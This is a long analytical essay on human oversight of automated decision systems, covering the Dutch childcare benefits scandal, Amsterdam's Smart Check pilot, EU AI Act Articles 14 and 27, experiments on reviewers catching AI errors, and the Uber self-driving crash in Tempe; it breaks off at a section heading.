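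In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority's report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* found that the nationality indicator was discriminatory, and that it was unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. Toeslagen had already dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018, when it stopped helping to predict errors. But the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) later acknowledged that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was used to show how long someone had been in the country. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls such an indicator a proxy, meaning a seemingly neutral feature that correlates with a protected one. The ministry also analysed about 79,000 people whom officials reviewed between 2014 and 2019, and found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch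 nationality were overrepresented compared with all benefit recipients.

Toeslagen also retrained the model on cases it had selected. If an official stopped a benefit because a form was missing, the application was probably added to the training data as an example of an incorrect application. The model could then learn to flag people who struggled with paperwork rather than people who weren't entitled to the benefit. Toeslagen also included some randomly chosen applications in the training data, which would have limited this effect, but nobody knows by how much.

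### What the reviewing officials knew

The officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. Not seeing the score has a benefit, because an official who has not seen a score of 0.93 cannot be swayed by it, and automation bias is a real danger in this kind of work. But these officials worked in teams for intensive supervision, so they had reason to be suspicious of a file even though they did not know why it had been selected.

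It also left them unable to correct the model. For example, if the model selected a mother mainly because her nursery was 40 km from her home, an official who knew the reason could find out with a phone call that the nursery was next to her office. Without the reason, the official would have to check the whole claim and ask for documents, and each request would add to the risk of something going missing. When Toeslagen began designing a replacement in 2020, it decided that officials should know why they had received a file and should tell the applicant.

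### What happened to the families

Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen officials could stop the benefit after a review and reclaim past payments if some information was missing or if the parents had not paid a small part of their own share of the costs. In a hypothetical case, parents who had received €12,000 and had paid €200 too little of their own share could owe the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

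Officials also skipped a legal safeguard, which required them to send a reminder and let its deadline pass before stopping a benefit. Toeslagen's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), included 100 childcare cases in which the model selected the application and the office then stopped the benefit. Officials had requested documents in 92 of them, received no reply or an incomplete one in 88, and sent a reminder in 6.

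In about 12% of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model selected, Toeslagen also labelled the applicant as having acted with intent or gross negligence. A family given this label could lose its right to a personal repayment plan, and Toeslagen sometimes applied it solely because the debt was large enough.

Repayments ran to tens of thousands of euros, according to Dutch News (2023). Parents could contest decisions, but few did. In the study's sample of 600 childcare files, applicants lodged 67 objections or requests for revision, and 46 succeeded. Dutch News's (2023) claim that parents had no opportunity to appeal is therefore not quite right. Some parents lost their jobs, homes or marriages, as Dutch News (2021) reported, and hundreds of children were removed from their homes as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

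### Who could have stopped it

Staff and data specialists at Toeslagen built the model in 2013 and chose most of its indicators. In her 2021 account to parliament, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen did not name anyone who had approved it. She also could not promise that the documents she released were complete, because most had never reached a central archive. Under data protection law, the Minister of Finance was responsible for the model.

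Toeslagen's management team had the power to stop the model, and did so in July 2020 because the model did not comply with the GDPR. It had already been idle since November 2019 because the office needed its reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. The team adopted the model's data protection impact assessment in March 2021, sixteen months after the last run.

Warnings began in the first year. In 2013 the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After hearing Toeslagen's explanation, he concluded that the rules did not discriminate by design but could in practice. A risk owner would have had to find out whether they did. Toeslagen evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the yield, but did not properly examine whom the model selected until late 2019.

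In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised Toeslagen's approach as disproportionately harsh. The same year Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at Toeslagen, advised in a memo that the office had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. Also in 2017, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for checks. Toeslagen's director corrected that statement in April 2019. The data protection authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, complained that the tax authority had misled it several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

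Parliament's first inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), in December of that year. It found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had all played a part in the scandal, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). This is probably fair, but such widely shared responsibility makes it hard to hold any one person to account.

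### Who answered for it

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's third cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then led the next cabinet. Also in January 2021, the public prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Dutch State is immune from prosecution.

The data protection authority fined the Minister of Finance a total of €2.75 million for three violations, one of which involved the nationality indicator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021)). The minister admitted all three, and the fines were in effect a payment from one part of the state to another.

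The compensation budget is heading towards €12 billion (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*), more than 4,000 times the fines. The government promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, and those with larger losses can claim more. They can do so through the ministry's online desk, which may make an offer within a month, or through a foundation called SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose SGH. In September it was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027 (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026)). By mid-October it was expected to miss the target, and each year of delay costs about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026)).

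The newspaper NRC found that the ministry had paid compensation to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims of the scandal, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about these payments, and the extra cases slowed down help for genuine victims (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). Ignored warnings had also contributed to the original scandal.

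Children can now also seek redress in court. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, the District Court of The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### How much of the damage the model did

Amnesty's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), attributes false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents to the model. Amnesty's background document, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), more cautiously calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

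The evidence suggests that most recognised victims got into trouble in some way other than being selected by the model, such as through a fraud investigation into a whole childcare agency. By January 2024 the state had recognised as victims about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected, or roughly 7%. If the ministry's mistaken payments alone went to 20,000 people, the total number of recognised victims must be much higher than 5,500.

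Toeslagen's study also compared how officials treated people in 600 childcare files picked by the model and 600 picked mainly because the benefit was high. It found no sign that officials treated the first group more harshly. Excluding files chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, the state had recognised 146 of 500 people in the first group as victims and 145 of 500 in the second. Both shares are far above 7% because the study deliberately included many bad outcomes and these files concerned only childcare. The second method used some of the model's prepared data and Toeslagen's own staff coded the files, which weakens the comparison, but a large difference in treatment would probably still have shown up.

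The number of available staff determined how many files officials reviewed, so removing nationality from the model would have led them to review other families instead. This would have spread the burden more fairly, but about the same number of people would have faced the same rules. Reducing the total harm would have required milder rules or fewer checks.

But the strict rules also shaped the model. They determined what counted as an incorrect application, and the model learned from those examples to look for similar ones. It then selected people on low incomes disproportionately for the strictest checks, although they were least able to bear the financial consequences of a mistake. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, also criticised Toeslagen for confusing the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. The objection that the law caused most of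 the harm is still largely right, and better oversight of the model alone would have helped only in part. Oversight that followed selected families to the end of the process could have done more, because it would have exposed how the rules affected them.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From 2021 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for closer review, and tried to make it fair from the start. The model used 15 data points and learned from past cases, according to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, and an employee checked each flagged application. The city tested the model for bias by age, country of birth and nationality, among other things. It also committed to deciding after a pilot whether the method was an improvement, whereas Toeslagen ran its model for more than six years without such a decision point.

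The first tests revealed bias, so the city revised the model and tried it on live applications. Some bias remained, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by three news organisations. One of them, MIT Technology Review, reported that the city found the system neither fair nor effective. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project. The important measures were how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups and whether its flags were better than the caseworkers' choices.

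Numbers like these leave much uncertain. Suppose a pilot wrongly flags 32 of 400 women (8%) and 24 of 400 men (6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. More data would settle the question, but collecting it would expose more applicants to a model that may be biased. A city also can't know how many errors it missed among applications that nobody investigated.

Even with perfect data, someone would have to choose which kind of fairness to aim for. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 200 faulty applications in the first and 100 in the second. A model catches half the faulty applications in each group and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The error rates are identical, but 40 of the 140 flags in the first group are wrong (29%), compared with 45 of the 95 in the second (47%). When faults are more common in one group than another, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise both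 the error rates and the share of flags that are wrong. An elected alderman is better placed than a data specialist to choose between them.

However, cancelling Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. Caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and they may have their own biases.

### What Article 27 would have changed

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain deployers first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has to describe:

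- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they risk;
- the human oversight, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Toeslagen's model would probably have been covered because it delayed payments, although Toeslagen could have argued that the model only chose files and left eligibility to officials. The exemption for low-risk systems would not have applied, because it excludes profiling and the data protection authority classified the model as profiling.

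An honest assessment in 2013 would have had to name foreign nationals as an affected group and state that reviewers did not know why they had been given a file. A manual check sounds harmless by itself, so much would have depended on whether the assessor also considered that a family might owe a year's benefit afterwards. Toeslagen could not have changed the repayment law, but it could have stopped using the model or told the minister what it had found.

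The impact assessment required by Article 27 might not have prevented the scandal. The GDPR already called for an impact assessment, and Toeslagen finished its own only after abandoning the model. Article 27 doesn't require the market surveillance authority to approve the assessment, or the deployer to drop the system if the results are poor. The Act's fines for deployers cover breaches of Article 26 but not Article 27, so any penalty for breaching Article 27 depends on national law.

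Amsterdam did more than Article 27 would require, which is a description of risks before first use. The city also tested its model for those risks, revised it and tested it again in a pilot on live cases. The bias that ended the project appeared in that pilot, which would already have counted as use under the Act. The duty to update an assessment when it is no longer accurate would therefore have mattered more in Amsterdam than the initial assessment.

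The Omnibus gave deployers more leeway on these assessments, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Amnesty contributed to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), which objects that the amendments as a whole weaken safeguards before those safeguards have applied. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it was also preparing guidelines with a template for the assessment. A template that covers what happens to people after the system selects them would be more useful to a benefits office than one that covers only the model.

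## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Officials in the Toeslagen scandal did not know why the model had picked the files they reviewed, so the case provides little evidence about reviewers who have the information they need. Experiments can test such reviewers, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can observe how reviewers respond to them. Most of the experiments below found that reviewers let many errors through. Some also found that reviewers reject good advice, which can cancel out the benefit of catching errors.

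### Recruiters and loan officers in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested oversight in hiring and lending. The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, each participant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each then decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained models to predict the results. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

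In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices, each between two applicants. 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The screen showed the AI's grades for each characteristic and for the applicant overall. The researchers warned the generic group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

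Participants followed the fair AI and the discriminatory "generic" AI equally often, about 55% of the time, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched the AI 50% of the time. This weak influence still changed which applicants were chosen. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

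A small bias matters if it always favours the same group. Suppose a tool changes 5 in every 100 hiring choices between a man and a woman, always in the man's favour. A recruiter making twelve choices would hardly notice, but across 10,000 choices, 500 fewer women would get the job.

The professionals had some reason to follow the discriminatory AI. It was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' own checks (91% versus 85% for hiring), and the experiment rewarded accuracy. Employers create a similar conflict when they judge recruiters by how well new staff perform. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

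Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Their own judgment therefore made their selections worse on average, at least by the measure used to set their pay. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

### When review makes results worse

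Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of the 50 errors and wrongly overturn 4% of the 950 correct results. They fix 15 errors, which leaves 35, and add 38 new ones. After the review, 73 cases are wrong instead of 50.

To generalise, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. Without review, the share of wrong results is *e*. With review it is *e* × (1 − *c*) + *f* × (1 − *e*). The second figure is lower than the first only if

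*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

In the example, *f* × (1 − *e*) is 0.04 × 0.95, or 0.038. Dividing by the 5% error rate gives 0.76, so reviewers would have to catch more than 76% of the errors. Reviewers who catch 30% would have to wrongly overturn fewer than 15 of the 950 correct results, or about 1.6%.

The required catch rate rises steeply as the AI improves:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate needed if reviewers wrongly overturn 4% of correct results |
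|---|---|
| 20% | More than 16% |
| 10% | More than 36% |
| 5% | More than 76% |
| 1% | Unattainable, since even catching every error would not be enough |

This rule counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. If each of the AI's errors does three times as much harm as a wrong override, the threshold in the example falls from 76% to about 25%, and the same reviewers become worth having. A company can also choose which cases to review. If the AI can identify 100 doubtful cases that contain 30 of the 50 errors, reviewers who look only at those do a tenth of the work. They catch 9 errors and add about 3, which lowers the total from 50 to 44.

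Few studies measure both how often reviewers catch AI errors and how often they wrongly override correct outputs. A vendor or employer who reports only the caught errors omits the errors that reviewers introduced.

### Doctors given wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 included 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered advice, and the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

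In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That figure is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

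The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals did allow that comparison. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect advice reduced their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided, although correct advice helped them a great deal.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants scored 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez's (2026) review of this literature, *Augmentation or erosion?* Doctors may have rejected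 correct suggestions, or asked questions that did not bring out the model's best answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, but doctors would have even more to lose by overruling a stronger one.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowdworkers or unfamiliar tasks, while the other four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. This is a good reason to discount the older laboratory results. It is a weaker reason to discount the trial in Pakistan, where doctors were making diagnoses, although their mistakes could not harm real patients.

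*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, also found no sign of wholesale copying. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This does not show that the doctors noticed the chatbot's errors, because they may have paid it little attention.

### Reviews that improved results

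Later work by some of the same researchers shows that doctors can do better when warned about the particular case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

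Three other language models supplied the ratings behind the traffic light, so its warnings help doctors only if those models do not make the same mistakes as the model they rate. The trial also tested the two cues together, so the benefit cannot be attributed to either one alone.

Review can also improve when AI makes the evidence easier to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met legal requirements, such as stating the right balance and the debtor's address. Compared with people working alone, those using an AI assistant that cited the documents made 62% fewer errors on the balance and 48% fewer on the address, and worked 24% to 34% faster. This comparison doesn't show whether they also made fewer errors than the AI would have made alone.

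The largest medical trial involved 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. According to Sánchez, readings supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial shows that people and AI can work well together on a narrow task such as reading a scan, but it is weaker evidence that a person will notice when the AI is wrong.

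Two studies of AI research assistants address that question more directly. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) had three experts assess 280 runs of AI-assisted social science without knowing how each had been produced, and concluded that human oversight made the work more reliable. However, the study counted a run as a success for oversight when the human detected a design flaw and refused to approve publication. Because this measure is based on bad papers getting through, it reveals little about how many good papers an overcautious reviewer blocks.

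In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by a team of AI agents in three experiments. These low figures understate the scientist's vigilance, because the agents caught many of their own errors. They also understate the value of the scientist's contribution, since a reviewer who catches few errors can still be worth having if nobody else would catch them. The agents were good at diagnosing faults in code and logs, while the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure.

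### Too little information

A reviewer who cannot see the basis for an AI system's output lacks the third ability in Article 14(4), which is to interpret that output correctly. Attempts to fix this by giving reviewers more information have had mixed results.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when they had a long log of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. This may be particularly bad for a company, because the reviewers, and probably their managers, will believe the problem is solved.

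Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after receiving an explanation of how the algorithm worked and using it for several rounds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

The debt claims suggest that citations are more useful to reviewers than explanations. With a citation, the reviewer can check the AI's balance against a document the AI did not write. An explanation usually comes from the same system that made the mistake, and it can be clear and plausible but still wrong. A recruiter would probably gain more from a link to the CV line that the model treated as missing experience than from a paragraph about how the model weighs experience.

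### Too little time

A recruiter with four hours to review 300 files has 48 seconds for each. At that speed, she cannot monitor the system well enough to spot anomalies, the first ability listed in Article 14(4), however good the interface is.

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI coding agents, said they checked less when time was short, the stakes seemed low, or the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. The study also found mismatches between participants' confidence, how much they checked and how many defects they found. The self-reports are consistent with the common-sense view that people check less when they are short of time, but they are weaker evidence than a trial that varied the time at random.

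Having enough time does not ensure that reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, and flawed advice still misled them. An employer who cuts the recruiter's load from 300 files to 30 makes a real review possible, but would still need to measure whether the recruiter does one.

### Rare errors

People get worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this decline as well documented in research on human vigilance. The decline undermines the second ability listed in Article 14(4), staying aware of automation bias, because a reviewer who has seen a tool be right 200 times in a row feels that experience justifies trusting it on the next file.

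Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system works reliably, it makes sense for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they can develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

This makes the break-even rule harder to satisfy, because as the AI's error rate falls, reviewers need to catch a larger share of its errors but are likely to catch a smaller share. The trials of doctors may therefore overstate how well human review works. In the groups that received flawed advice, the advice was wrong in half the cases, and few hospitals would keep a tool with that error rate.

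Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked later tasks more carefully after noticing an obvious error or learning that they had missed one. One participant, who had felt sure of passing all three tasks, began to suspect a trap after learning that one was wrong. Telling reviewers which errors they missed may therefore make them check more carefully than a general warning about automation bias would, but reviewers who expect traps may also start overturning correct results.

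### Penalties for overriding

The fourth ability in Article 14(4) includes overriding or reversing the output. A button is enough to provide this ability formally, but even a little extra effort discourages people from using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably.

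Penalties at work can be much larger than those in the experiments. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who leaves some wrong outputs alone because every override requires a report. The Commission's interviews with recruiters and loan officers are consistent with this, as participants were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines. But no experiment here threatened anyone's bonus or promotion, so the size of the effect of such penalties is unknown.

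Removing every obstacle to overriding the machine would not necessarily help, because obstacles also deter wrong overrides. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 15 errors and added 38. If a short form asking for reasons reduced these figures to 12 and 10, reviewers would catch fewer errors, but total errors would fall from 73 to 48, slightly fewer than with no review. The best design would probably ask reviewers for the same effort whether they confirm or override, so that they don't agree with the machine just to save effort.

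### Lost skill

The fourth ability also includes deciding not to use the system in a given case, but a person who can no longer do the work unaided has no real choice.

The best-known evidence comes from experienced Polish doctors who used AI to find polyps during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. After they had used AI routinely, they did so in 22.4% of procedures performed without it, according to HMP Global Learning Network's account of the 2025 study. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News. But the study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods.

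A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after using AI. The measure was the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
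| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level in an analysis that adjusted for differences among patients and among doctors.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Most of these doctors also did only a hundred or a few hundred procedures with the AI, which may be too few to lose a habit. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed. Skill loss is a reasonable worry, but no study with a strong design has confirmed it yet.

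Neither study tested whether doctors had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Someone who finds fewer polyps unaided seems likely to also notice fewer that the AI has missed. An employer could check this directly by occasionally having recruiters assess some files without the score.

### Green's critique and the four conditions

Doubts about human oversight are older than the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. The evidence suggested that people could not do the oversight the policies required, so the prospect of human review made faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green wanted public bodies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it.

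Sterz and colleagues think this kind of criticism risks throwing out a useful safeguard. Human operators do sometimes correct a system's mistakes, and the better question is when. Their answer is that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that she can really change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
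- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action, carry it out and keep her attention on the task;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

The first three conditions together make an overseer morally responsible for the outcome. So a recruiter who could not have known that a score was wrong was not an effective overseer, and does not deserve blame for confirming it. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this account of moral responsibility as a definition of legal responsibility. In an experiment where people oversaw a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how participants saw themselves. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash. This supports the link between the four conditions and responsibility, but not the claim that they make people better at catching errors.

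The conditions explain several of the results well. When Qazi and colleagues gave doctors a better idea of which advice to doubt, the doctors' scores rose. When overriding the AI took more effort, people corrected it less. The recruiters and loan officers had the power to choose and had been told about the discrimination, but their pay and loyalties gave them other priorities. Sterz and colleagues had described nearly the same problem, using the example of a hiring manager who is supposed to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates.

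The doctors in Pakistan are a harder case. They had full authority, relevant expertise, training on AI and a reasonable amount of time, and nothing suggests that they wanted to get the diagnosis wrong. It could be said in defence of the four conditions that the doctors lacked epistemic access because they did not realise that the advice was flawed, but if missing an error proves that the overseer did not know enough, no failure could count against the theory. An employer needs to know beforehand whether the recruiter knows enough, and the conditions do not specify how much knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept that effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much is sufficient.

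The four conditions also set no limit on wrong overrides. In the example above, where the threshold is 76%, a conscientious recruiter with good information could catch 60% of the errors and still make the results worse. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the stronger part of the debate, but it is compatible with the conditions. An employer can use the conditions to design the review and diagnose its failures, and measure both missed errors and wrong overrides to see whether the review is worth having.

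Sterz and colleagues match the five abilities in Article 14(4) to the conditions of power, knowledge and self-control, but find little there about the overseer's intentions. An employer could give its recruiters all five abilities and still pay them in a way that rewards following a discriminatory score.

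## Two fatal crashes and the blame placed on the human supervisor

Participants in those experiments who missed an error risked little more than part of their payment. In two American crashes, people died while the person supervising an automated car was looking at a phone or reaching for one, and prosecutors and a jury had to decide who was responsible. Both cases fall under US law, and the AI Act would not directly govern either car in Europe because it leaves cars mainly to vehicle legislation. But both companies relied on a person to catch what the machine missed, which is also the role Article 14 gives an overseer.

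### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault.

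| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
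| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car was travelling at 63 km/h (39 mph) when it hit Herzberg. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this and used motorised dummies in its training course to prepare operators for it.

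### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had the software wait one second whenever avoiding a crash required braking beyond a set limit. The delay allowed time for the software to check the hazard and for the operator to take over, but the software did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After that second, it braked up to the limit only if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

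The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber's software switched that system off whenever it was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, also found that the factory system either avoided a dummy or slowed the car significantly.

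After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority, and kept both systems switched on. Uber could therefore have solved the technical conflict earlier. Instead, it had removed an automatic safeguard and relied on a person, reversing the usual ranking of safety measures.

### One operator, whom nobody checked

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then combined the jobs so that it could run more cars, reasoning that a new tablet had made the recording easier. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

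Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. A camera was recording her, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation. Uber knew that operators were breaking its ban on phones, because it caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, dismissing nine and retraining nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

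The test division had no safety department or safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. One person was therefore responsible for both running the tests and judging whether they were safe, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, accused the company itself of complacency for dropping the second employee when the tests seemed to be going well.

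### Who answered for Herzberg's death

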